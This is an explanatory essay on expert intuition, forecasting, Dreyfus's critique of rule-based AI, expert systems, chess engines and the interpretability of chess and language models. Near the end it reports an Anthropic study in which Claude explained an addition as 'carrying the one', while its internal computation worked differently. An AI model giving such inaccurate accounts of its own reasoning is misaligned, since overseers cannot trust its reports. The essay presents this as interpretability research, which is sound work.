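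In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) measured how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On nuclear weapons, specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 for five-year forecasts to 0.97 for 25-year forecasts, while other forecasters' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from about 0.86 to about 0.75.

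Kahneman and Klein inferred from the experts' failure to beat novices that the environment had no valid cues. The border results expose a gap in that reasoning. Specialists had no advantage over well-informed outsiders on borders, yet both groups beat forecasts based on the average rate of change, even at 25 years. Valid cues therefore existed, but outsiders could use them as well as specialists could.

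The nuclear results also suggest that Kahneman and Klein's second condition is too narrow if it requires personal feedback on the judgment in question. Nobody in 1988 had spent years making 25-year forecasts and learning how they turned out. The specialists probably relied on what their field had already worked out about why countries build nuclear weapons. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning, and compare it to medical students learning from thousands of past studies before they see a patient. The specialists also spent about a minute on each country, so their forecasts resemble intuitions more than the superforecasters' answers do.

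This is still a small study, with only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. The researchers had also chosen things that change slowly, so that forecasters had a chance of being right. Such things can be easy to predict even decades ahead. For example, a 1980 forecast quoted by the funder Coefficient Giving put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Kahneman and Klein's pessimism therefore seems too sweeping, though it may be right for events that depend on a single leader or accident.

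The political scientist Daniel Treisman, commenting on the nuclear study, proposed a refinement that he calls causal regularity. He argues that specialists have an advantage when the causes of an event are moderately regular, because everyone can predict events with very regular causes and nobody can predict those with very irregular ones. Building a bomb requires a fairly definite set of means and motives, while borders change for many different local reasons. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* makes a similar argument about how well structured a problem is. In its experiment, experts facing a moderately ill-structured problem chose fewer but more informative pieces of evidence than novices and judged more accurately.

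When no outcomes are available, experts may have no way to settle a disagreement. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's mind much.

### Where Kahneman and Klein still differ

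In a joint interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, Klein said that people should treat a gut feeling as important data and deliberately evaluate it, never simply trust it. Kahneman agreed that intuitions need checking, but said that people have to follow them when time is short. He was warier than Klein of intuition about unique or nearly unique problems, such as whether a company should enter a new market.

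Klein and Kahneman disagreed more clearly about checklists. Klein likes them for repetitive tasks in predictable settings, such as preparing an aircraft for take-off. In messier settings, he thinks people can use a checklist to look up what to do if a condition holds, but they need expertise to judge whether it does. The neonatal nurses had the same difficulty when deciding whether a sign counted. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most when validity is low, because they are then most likely to be overconfident. But his checklist would cover how the decision is made, including whether several reports all come from one source. A board could check that without knowing much about the company it wants to buy, so Klein's objection applies less to this kind of checklist.

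Kahneman would also have people gather the facts before relying on intuition. Klein worries that methods for reducing errors can also prevent insights, and that without a first impression people won't know which facts to look for. Both recommend Klein's premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member writes down possible reasons.

### Must someone be able to name the cues?

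Kahneman and Klein's requirement that valid cues be specifiable in principle is weak. The cues could still be numerous, have no names in ordinary language, or never be listed by anyone. Elsewhere they use a stricter standard, defining validity by "objectively identifiable" cues. A nurse could already be using "sick eyes" successfully, but the cue might not meet that standard until someone found a reliable way to score it.

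We can test a judgment without listing the cues behind it. If a nurse rates many new babies and her ratings predict which of them turn out to be infected, she must be picking up something valid. We would still have to rule out the typhoid physician's mistake by checking that her ratings did not affect the outcomes.

Shanteau asked where experts perform well, and his table links good performance to problems that can be broken into parts. Dane, Rockmann and Pratt asked where intuition does well compared with analysis, and found that it does relatively well in tasks that can't be broken into parts. Both findings can be true, because an accountant may be very good at a problem with clear parts and still do better by working through them than by relying on intuition.

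There is also some direct evidence that experience can improve separate parts of a judgment. Bonner (1990) found that knowledge of the specific task could help experienced auditors both choose cues and weight them. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a test for a future tournament, running from 2024 to 2049, in which non-specialists would get a checklist for nuclear forecasts. It would include questions such as whether a country has the technical means and whether its leaders think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. If people with the checklist forecast as well as specialists, the specialists' judgment could be broken into parts and taught, at least for this task. The researchers expect a checklist to help less with border disputes, because the causes vary too much from one dispute to the next.

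## Dreyfus's argument against rule-based AI

Tetlock and colleagues hope their checklist for nuclear forecasts will pass specialists' knowledge on to people who lack that experience. From the 1960s, many AI researchers hoped to do the same for computers by asking experts for their rules and writing them into programs. Hubert Dreyfus argued for three decades that this would not produce expert performance, because experts do not judge by following rules.

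### A program made of rules

Symbolic AI is the attempt to produce intelligence by applying explicit rules to explicit representations. Dreyfus (1991) traces it to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who concluded by 1955 that strings of bits in a computer could stand for features of the world as well as numbers. For example, if one string stands for "the patient has a fever" and a rule links fever to infection, the program can record a possible infection.

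An expert system applies this method to one narrow field. Edward Shortliffe's MYCIN, which he described in 1976, diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, quotes its Rule 85, which has four conditions:

- The sample came from the patient's blood.
- The organism is gram-negative, meaning that it does not hold a standard purple stain.
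- The organism is shaped like a rod.
- The patient has weak defences against infection.

If all four conditions hold, the rule gives "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

MYCIN worked backwards from a question, such as which organism was causing the infection. It found the relevant rules, checked their conditions and asked the doctor for any missing facts. It then multiplied each rule's strength by the certainty of its least certain condition. If the doctor was sure of the laboratory results but only 0.8 certain that the patient's defences were weak, Rule 85 would support *Pseudomonas* with a strength of 0.48. If another rule supported it with a strength of 0.5, MYCIN would add half the difference between 0.48 and 1, for a total of 0.74.

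A system like MYCIN could easily have handled the rash and fever in the invented illness, because Rule 85 applies only when its conditions occur together.

To get such rules, a programmer went through cases with an expert and wrote down rules that seemed to explain the expert's decisions. The programmer then ran the program on new cases, showed the expert its mistakes and asked what rule would have prevented them. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, called this work knowledge engineering. He knew that experts could not just recite their rules, but he believed that painstaking questioning about many specific problems would bring them out. The interviews with neonatal nurses give this belief some support.

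### The alchemy paper

Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI before expert systems became common. RAND, a research organisation in California, hired him through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to assess Newell and Simon's research (Brey, 2001). He presented his assessment in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965).

Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Dreyfus compared these predictions with what had happened since. In 1960 the chess program that Newell and Simon had written with J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a program that translated well. Dreyfus found the same pattern across the field, in which early success on simple tasks raised hopes and unexpected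 difficulties followed. He argued that a step towards a goal is not necessarily progress, just as climbing a tree is not progress towards reaching the moon.

Dreyfus based his explanation partly on a chess player whom Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player noticed that one of his opponent's rooks was undefended, and then worked through ways of attacking it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". He accepted that computers could count out moves. But if the player had found the rook by counting out unconsciously, Dreyfus asked, why didn't he carry on unconsciously until the best move came to mind, instead of switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process?

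Dreyfus makes a good argument that chess players do two different things, and later research on recognition and search largely agrees with it. But the argument does not show that a computer can do only one of them. The program CHREST recognises familiar patterns on a chessboard without searching through moves, so computers can run processes other than search. Dreyfus's evidence did not support his claim that significant progress on the harder tasks would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only prototype.

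AI researchers reacted angrily. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert mocked the idea that an arm controlled by a digital computer could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. He also discussed whether Simon had hidden his program's difficulties, as Dreyfus had implied. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program from MIT. The loss did not disprove his claim, which was about the programs of 1965, but it showed the risk of inferring a permanent limit from a few years of slow progress.

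### Four assumptions

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus attributed researchers' continued confidence to four assumptions that he thought they had never properly defended.

| Assumption | What it claims | Dreyfus's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | The brain processes information in on/off steps, as a digital computer does | Neurons may carry information in how fast they fire, which varies continuously |
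| Psychological | The mind applies formal rules to separate pieces of information | The only evidence is programs that partly match what a few people say while solving simple problems |
| Epistemological | Rules can describe all intelligent behaviour, and a computer can use them to reproduce it | A rule that describes a skill may not be enough to produce it |
| Ontological | The world consists of independent facts that mean the same in every situation | Which facts matter, and what they mean, depends on the situation |

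An AI program does not need all four assumptions to be true. If rules can reproduce expert behaviour, an engineer need not care whether the expert's mind uses them. Dreyfus saw this, and considered the epistemological assumption harder to attack than the psychological one. In his example, a cyclist rides along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. This rule describes successful cycling, but there is no reason to think that the cyclist follows it, even unconsciously.

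He then had to show that a computer could not use such a rule either. His case depended largely on the problem of determining what is relevant. To recognise two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. But it can pick out the features of a face only if it has already identified the picture as showing people and not, say, clouds. Dreyfus argued that a rule-based program would need a further rule to recognise each context, without end. His conclusion does not follow for chess, because the rules of the game define the pieces and squares in advance. He therefore classed chess as an activity that people could formalise in principle, and everyday language as one they could not.

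### The argument from skill

Dreyfus later admitted that he had lacked an argument against people who thought that rules could represent skills. Stuart supplied one with his account of the stages of skill. The brothers used it against expert systems in *Mind over Machine* (1986). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Beginners learn a skill by following rules.
2. Experts no longer use those rules, because they have met so many similar situations that the right response simply comes to mind.
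3. When an interviewer asks experts for their rules, they recall the ones they learned as beginners or invent some that seem to fit what they do.
4. A program built from these rules therefore works in the way a less experienced person does.
5. Such a program can become competent but not expert.

Few AI researchers would dispute that beginners often follow rules, but Feigenbaum and Dreyfus disagreed about whether people still follow them after becoming skilled. Feigenbaum argued that people who learned to tie their shoelaces by a rule still follow it unconsciously. Dreyfus answered that this was like saying adults ride bicycles with invisible training wheels because they needed real ones as children.

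The reply shows that we can't infer what experts do now from how they learned. But we can't check an expert's brain for rules the way we can check a bicycle for training wheels. The brothers rely on what experts notice about their own performance, and people can carry out many steps without noticing them, as they do when they locate a snapped twig. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had conceded in 1980 that the brain might store experience as rules. To show that it doesn't, they would have needed evidence about errors, reaction times or brain activity that fits their account better than a rule-based one.

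Newell and Simon had no such evidence either. They wrote that the main evidence for their view was the absence of any specific rival theory of how intelligence works. That absence justified further work on their theory but only weakly supported it.

The claim that experts only recall or invent rules is partly right. A surgeon may well repeat a textbook rule she no longer uses, or make up a plausible reason for a decision afterwards. But the neonatal nurses named some cues that they had neither learned from textbooks nor made up. Experts can therefore sometimes report what they learned from experience, especially when an interviewer asks about particular cases, though they may still be unable to report everything a program would need.

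The argument is weakest where it infers how well a program performs from how it works. *Mindless Machines*, an essay attacking expert systems, claims that no program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts. Yet a program may apply a beginner's rules far better than any beginner could, because it retains all of them and can apply thousands in seconds. Most of Goldberg's models were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Because their weights came from statistics rather than interviews, these models don't directly refute the essay's claim, but they do show that a program can outperform the people it imitates, even with a cruder method.

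### How well expert systems did

MYCIN provides a more direct test, because its rules did come from experts. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a comparison of drug recommendations for ten patients with meningitis. The recommendations came from MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, three less experienced people and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight specialists from elsewhere then judged the recommendations without knowing which were MYCIN's.

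The judges found 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the five Stanford specialists and 30 per cent for a medical student. If the brothers' conclusion held in every field, at least some of the specialists should have beaten the program, but none did.

But the study was small. Each score came from 80 ratings, and MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings to the best specialist's 50. The judges rated agreement with their own views, not whether patients recovered, and they evidently disagreed with one another a good deal. Most importantly, MYCIN and the specialists worked from written summaries of the cases. Someone else had already examined the patients and decided what to record, so the test could not measure skill in noticing that a patient looks ill.

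Dreyfus called MYCIN one of the most impressive practical programs of its time. He thought it succeeded because its task was narrow enough for a programmer to decide in advance what might be relevant. He also thought that in medicine a computer could make up for poor judgment by storing more facts about drugs than a doctor could remember. But he maintained that every field with a successful expert system still had masters who outperformed the system.

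INTERNIST-1, another medical program, fits this prediction well. It covered most of internal medicine and drew on the knowledge of one eminent physician, Jack Myers. In 1982 Myers and two colleagues tested it on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that involved 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program made 25 of them, the hospital doctors who had treated the patients made 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal made 35. The two programs differed in many ways, but the results suggest that stated rules worked better for meningitis than for internal medicine as a whole.

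Rules also needed constant maintenance. The computer manufacturer Digital used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order required. Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that XCON had more than 6,000 rules and that about half of them changed every year. This maintenance made rule-based systems expensive, but it is little evidence about how experts think, because a human expert would also have had to learn about each new product.

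The difficulty was much worse for common sense. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had proposed in 1958 to give computers everyday knowledge as logical statements. In his 1986 *Reply to Dreyfus's*, he accepted the brothers' history of the field as roughly correct but complained that they had left out this programme, which he said he had always expected to be hard. Dreyfus thought it was more than hard, because he saw common sense as mostly skill in dealing with people and things, which a list of facts leaves out.

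In 1984 Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to write down the millions of facts and rules of thumb that people take for granted. One of his examples was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers know that Mary wanted the dog, but a program needs facts about dogs, windows and shopping to work this out. Dreyfus predicted that Cyc would fail, because the more facts it contained, the longer it would take to find the relevant ones, whereas people find what is relevant more easily as they learn more. Lenat put his chance of success at 60 per cent. Cyc grew for decades and found some commercial uses, but it never came close to learning on its own from ordinary books, which Lenat had hoped it would do.

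### Champions without intuition

Board games test a different part of Dreyfus's case by showing whether a program needs anything like human intuition to beat the best human players. By 1979 the program CHESS 4.5 had won tournaments against strong players. It examined around three million positions per move, while a master considered fewer than a hundred. Dreyfus accepted that a world champion program was possible in principle, but he doubted that computers could look much further ahead without better ways of choosing which moves to examine. He expected some experts to keep beating the best programs wherever skill came from experience.

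In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It used special chips to examine up to 200 million positions a second. Simon's prediction had come true, thirty years late. That August, Michael Buro's program Logistello beat the world Othello champion, Takeshi Murakami, by six games to none.

Gobet and Chassy count the Deep Blue and Deep Fritz matches as evidence against Dreyfus, since neither program understood the position holistically. They dismiss the suggestion that Deep Blue's programmers gave it unfair help, and point out that programs on ordinary computers soon did as well. Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. In the last game, grandmaster commentators thought some of its manoeuvres were primitive, but they turned out to have deep strategic consequences.

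The matches refute Dreyfus's forecast, but they don't show that grandmasters play as Deep Blue does. Kasparov could not have examined 200 million positions a second, as Deep Blue did. He still came close to winning, which suggests that he relied on something very different, as Dreyfus had said of human players since 1965.

The two programs also got their knowledge in different ways. Deep Blue's programmers chose thousands of features for it to look for, with advice from grandmasters. Deep Blue combined these experts' stated knowledge with a great deal of search, and it surpassed them. Buro instead had Logistello estimate the value of board patterns from many positions whose results were known, so no Othello master had to supply those values.

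### What the argument leaves standing

Dreyfus sometimes claimed less than his critics thought. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, he agreed that a list of AI's failures did not prove intelligent machines impossible. He thought the optimists had to explain how a program could represent the human context or do without it. In 1992 he again wrote that nobody had proved rule-based AI could never work, though he considered it a dead end.

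He also accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that a computer could therefore, in principle, simulate it by solving equations. He argued that this would not prove AI researchers right, because they wanted programs that reason about the world, not about the chemistry of neurons. And he suspected that such a simulation might be physically impossible, citing Hans Bremermann's estimate that no computer can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass.

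That limit is far too high to support his suspicion. The brain has very roughly 10¹⁵ connections between neurons. If simulating each connection required processing a million bits a thousand times a second, the whole brain would need 10²⁴ bits per second, a tiny fraction of what Bremermann's limit allows a computer weighing one gram. We might still be unable to build such a simulation because we know too little about the brain.

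Dreyfus's best-supported claim is that interviewers cannot capture most expertise by collecting the rules that experts state. It fits the poor record of Cyc, the gap between INTERNIST-1 and the best diagnosticians, and the evidence that experts leave out much of what they know. MYCIN shows that the claim has exceptions in narrow fields where someone else supplies the cues. But an expert's inability to state her rules doesn't show that a computer couldn't do what her brain does. A program can also match an expert without sharing her intuition, as the programs that beat Kasparov at chess and Murakami at Othello did.

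## What neural networks learn from examples

Neural networks learn from examples, as the Othello program Logistello did, but they take the approach much further. A neural network turns an input, such as a chess position, into an output, such as a move, by multiplying and adding numbers in successive layers. The output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Programmers write a procedure that adjusts the weights using examples, rather than choosing the values themselves.

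Both sides of the debate over expertise can find some support in neural networks. Hubert Dreyfus held that expertise does not consist of rules, and networks learn without anyone writing rules for them. Simon held that recognition is built from parts, and researchers can open a network and look for parts in a way they can't with a grandmaster.

### From holograms to reinforcement learning

The Dreyfus brothers changed their minds about networks several times. In 1986 they thought that an expert recognises a situation by its similarity to one she remembers, perhaps as a hologram would. Stuart Dreyfus (2014), in *System 0*, admits that this was close to Simon's explanation, except that the brothers insisted the expert detects the similarity holistically. By 1988 they had learned that a network could go straight from a whole situation to a response. For the paperback edition of *Mind over Machine*,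 they replaced "pattern recognition" with "discrimination and association". The publisher mistakenly reprinted the 1986 text in 2000, so some later copies contain the view they had given up.

Hubert soon became less hopeful. In 1992, in a passage that Gobet and Chassy quote, he wrote that network research was probably "getting its deserved chance to fail". He doubted that networks would generalise from their examples as people do. The brothers told a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that the US Army trained to spot tanks among trees. The photographer had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the trees without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

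Hubert also saw serious problems with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Stuart was more optimistic. In a 2004 paper, "Totally Model-free Learned Skillful Coping", he described how a simple network might acquire a skill without forming rules or an internal model of its surroundings. By 2014 he thought reinforcement learning explained expert intuition.

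His version has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how well things will go from here. Suppose a baseball player is running to catch a ball. The critic estimates the chance of a catch at 0.6 before one step and 0.5 after it. The step earned no reward, so the earlier estimate was off by 0.1. The critic lowers that estimate, and the actor becomes less likely to choose that step in a similar situation. This lets the player improve single steps even though he finds out only at the end whether he has caught the ball. Gerald Tesauro used this method in a backgammon program that learned by playing itself and became about as good as the best human players. Its strongest versions also used features based on expert knowledge and looked a few moves ahead.

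Dreyfus thinks the brain learns skills in a similar way. He calls the system responsible "System 0" to distinguish it from the associative System 1. People with amnesia can learn to read mirror-reversed text without remembering the practice, while people with Parkinson's disease can lose skills but still remember facts. In a 2012 study, people practised a simplified form of Japanese chess for 15 weeks. As the players learned, brain areas linked to skills became more active when they chose moves quickly.

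This is good evidence that skills and factual memories depend on partly different brain systems. Dreyfus goes further and claims that nobody can explain such skills, even in principle, because they result from the combined effect of all relevant experience on the brain's connections. That does not follow, since a skill could be stored anywhere in the brain and still have parts. Dreyfus himself describes at least two parts, the actor and the critic.

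### How a network learns to choose a chess move

The clearest example of a network learning chess from a teacher comes from Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and trained it as follows:

1. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and extracted about 530 million positions.
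2. Stockfish, a chess program that searches, spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. An advantage worth one pawn, for instance, counts as a 59 per cent chance. This gave 15.3 billion examples.
3. The network received a position and a move as a string of symbols. It divided its estimate among 128 ranges, giving each a probability of containing the true winning chance. Its 270 million weights started out random, so its first estimates were worthless.
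4. The training procedure compared each estimate with Stockfish's. It worked out whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and changed all the weights slightly.
5. It did this 10 million times, using 4,096 examples each time.

To play, the program gets an estimate for every legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate. It can't simply look up the answer, because chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles in the main test began from a position in the training set.

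This network was not given the rule that a rook is worth more than a knight. But it learned from Stockfish, which searches through possible moves and whose evaluations derive from an earlier version that used human rules of thumb. The network may have absorbed some of those rules indirectly.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a purer case because it learned without a teacher or any human games. For each position, its network gives a probability for every move and an expected result for the game. The program also searches by following lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have worked well so far and that it has seldom tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program uses that evaluation to update its averages for the moves that led there.

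During training, AlphaZero played against itself and ran 800 of these simulations before each move. The network was then adjusted to match the search's preferences and the game's result more closely. Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a 5 per cent probability, but the search finds that it wins and uses most of its simulations on it. Training then raises that probability. In similar positions, the search will try the sacrifice sooner, leaving more simulations to look further ahead. Chase and Simon thought that a chess player's long analysis turns into recognition in much the same way.

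### Playing with and without search

Because the network and the search are separate, researchers can turn off the search, which they can't do with a grandmaster. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament in which each pair of programs played 400 games. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, ran 400 simulations per move when they searched. The table gives the tournament ratings.

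| Program | Network proposes a move | Network rates each option | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16 (50 milliseconds per legal move) | – | – | 2711 |

Search raised AlphaZero's rating by at least 478 points and Leela's by 440. A player with a lead that large would expect to score about 0.93 or 0.94 per game. Kasparov played only about 100 rating points worse when he had to divide his time among several opponents, but he could still search a little.

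The first column comes closest to the Dreyfus brothers' description of an expert, because the network goes from the position to a move without comparing results. AlphaZero and Leela were both weakest when they played this way. In the second column, the program considers every legal move but looks no further, whereas Klein's fire commanders usually considered only one option.

Ruoss and colleagues' network is best known for another rating, 2895, which it earned in fast games against people on Lichess. The researchers call this grandmaster level. The network reached only 2299 against other programs there, possibly because people resigned lost games that a program would have played on, or because programs were better at exploiting its occasional tactical mistakes. People and programs also rarely play each other on the site, so their ratings may not be comparable.

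The network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning, because it rated many moves as equally good. When its top five moves all had an estimated winning chance above 99 per cent, the program therefore checked those estimates against Stockfish's and, if they matched, played Stockfish's choice. This probably affected few games that were still in doubt, but it means the program did not play entirely without search.

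Better designs have narrowed the gap. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team adapted a transformer to chess, and it outplayed Ruoss and colleagues' network at a similar size. In one position, it finds the only move that draws by setting up a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent can't break into. But the strongest programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a scale used only for programs.

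### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it might have come to play well without anything like human chess ideas. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested this possibility in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021).

Each of the 20 main layers of AlphaZero's network produces 16,384 numbers for a position. The researchers looked for a weighted sum of these numbers, which they call a probe, that would predict a human concept, such as whether the opponent is threatening checkmate. A probe works like Goldberg's models of clinicians, except that its cues come from inside the network. The researchers fitted most probes to 100,000 positions and tested them on others. As a check, they also tried to predict the concepts directly from the board, and to predict random numbers from the network.

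By the tenth layer of a well-trained AlphaZero network, a probe could account for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was able to capture a queen or threatened mate. Many chess concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluations depended mostly on how many pieces each side had. King safety and piece mobility became important only later.

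Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, barely showed up. The probes were also designed to find human concepts, so they could easily have missed ideas that people have no name for.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, someone could guess the season from what the passengers on a train are wearing, but the driver doesn't need to look at their clothes to drive the train. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation, not causation.

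### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by strengthening that concept inside the network and seeing whether its moves change. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, then shifted the numbers slightly in that direction. When they strengthened known strategic themes this way, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes. This is better evidence than a probe alone that the concept has some effect on play.

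The researchers then looked for concepts that people might not know. They searched for the simplest direction that scored higher throughout a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred than in the lines it rejected. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't already play that way, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also removed concepts that they could describe just as well using positions from human games.

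Training the earlier version on examples of one concept improved its play on new examples of that concept much more than training on random positions did. Its play in other positions also improved somewhat. So a network can benefit from practising one component separately, at least when researchers chose that component because it is teachable.

Finally, four leading grandmasters tried to learn some of the concepts without being given definitions. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

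| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move of developing his bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back to that square. The pawn move left a weakness near Black's king that made a later queen sacrifice possible. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the idea clever.

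The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. The percentages correspond to about 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move.

If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, the Dreyfus brothers were right that people can learn to recognise something from examples without a definition. But the researchers found each concept by isolating one part of what AlphaZero's network computes. So a concept can be part of the process behind a judgment even when nobody has put it into words.

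### A network that looks ahead without searching

A network playing without search could still be doing some calculation inside its layers. McGrath and colleagues found a hint of this, since their probes could detect whether the opponent threatened mate on the next move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea more directly on Leela's network.

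The researchers used tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. For instance, a player might have to give up a knight so that her rook can deliver mate after the forced capture. The rook's move is the third in the sequence, counting both sides. If the network considers this move when it chooses the first, its internal activity for the rook's destination square should affect that choice.

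To check, the researchers altered each puzzle slightly so that the solution no longer worked. They ran the network on both versions and copied its activity for one square from the altered puzzle into the original, a method called activation patching. When they replaced the activity for the third move's destination, the network became much less likely to choose the correct first move. Replacing the activity for most other squares had far less effect. The researchers also found components that pass information from the third move's square to the first move's. A separate probe could predict the third move with 92 per cent accuracy in puzzles that the network solved.

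The second move's squares did not matter in the same way, and Jenner and colleagues are not sure why. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found signs that the network looks as far as the seventh move and considers more than one line, but the results varied widely by puzzle type. The network therefore looks ahead in some positions, but this does not show that it has a general search method.

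A network may also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles where the right move appears in the network's middle layers but the final output favors another. It concludes that the look-ahead still works in these cases, but that learned preferences override it. Similarly, the strong players in Bilalić's experiment kept returning to a familiar solution while looking for a better one, though the causes may be quite different.

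These findings complicate Stuart Dreyfus's idea that a trained network simply maps situations to actions. The network does map positions to moves, but it does so partly by computing what comes next, which no one could tell from the position and the move alone.

### What language models can report

A chess network can't explain its moves, but researchers can ask a language model how it reached an answer and compare its reply with what happened inside it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one version of the company's language model, Claude, added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the total, while another worked out that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

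This resembles the Dreyfus brothers' experts, who repeat the rules they learned as beginners when an interviewer asks how they work. Claude's explanation was wrong, but it had still reached its answer through steps that the researchers could identify.

A model does seem able to report some of its own processing. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a tool to find this processing, called the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the tool measures how internal activity affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. It can therefore identify a concept that the model is ready to put into words, even if the model never mentions it.

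Gurnee and colleagues call this set of reportable concepts the J-space. They found that Claude can use a concept there for many purposes. Once "France" is active, for example, Claude can name its capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts but lost much of its ability to reason. Most of its ordinary processing therefore seems to take place outside the part it can easily report.

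The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace, a concept from a theory about which information in the human brain becomes conscious. Two of the theory's developers discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). Whether or not Claude is conscious, the research is relevant to breaking judgment into parts because it shows that one system can contain both concepts it can report and processes it can't, and that researchers can study both. Most of the evidence comes from the company that built the model, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model.

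A model that can put a concept into words also may not be able to observe itself reliably. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, researchers planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Even under the best conditions, the most capable model tested detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time.

### Do networks support Dreyfus or Simon?

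The case for Dreyfus is that networks succeeded where hand-written rules had struggled. Nobody has written rules that recognise faces or hold a conversation as well as a trained network does. Even in chess, reasoning in words has worked poorly. As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known language model that had reached competition level this way, while Ruoss and colleagues' much smaller network played very well without words. This may change, because language models are improving quickly.

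But Hubert Dreyfus predicted that neural networks would fail, so their success supports his criticism of rules more than his view of what computers can do. Their success also gives little support to the claim that experts respond to situations as unanalysable wholes. AlphaZero's network contains identifiable concepts, and Leela's represents particular future moves. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a network trained on ordinary chess still chose legal moves in positions very different from any in its training data. That would be hard to explain if the network had only stored whole positions, and easier if it had learned reusable facts about how pieces move.

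Simon's supporters can cite these parts and AlphaZero's combination of recognition and search, but the parts differ from the ones Simon described. He thought of a chunk as a separate item in memory, linked to a move by something like a rule. AlphaZero represents a concept as a direction in thousands of numbers that also represent other concepts. Nobody has found a list of 50,000 chunks inside it, and researchers can explain only a fraction of what it computes.

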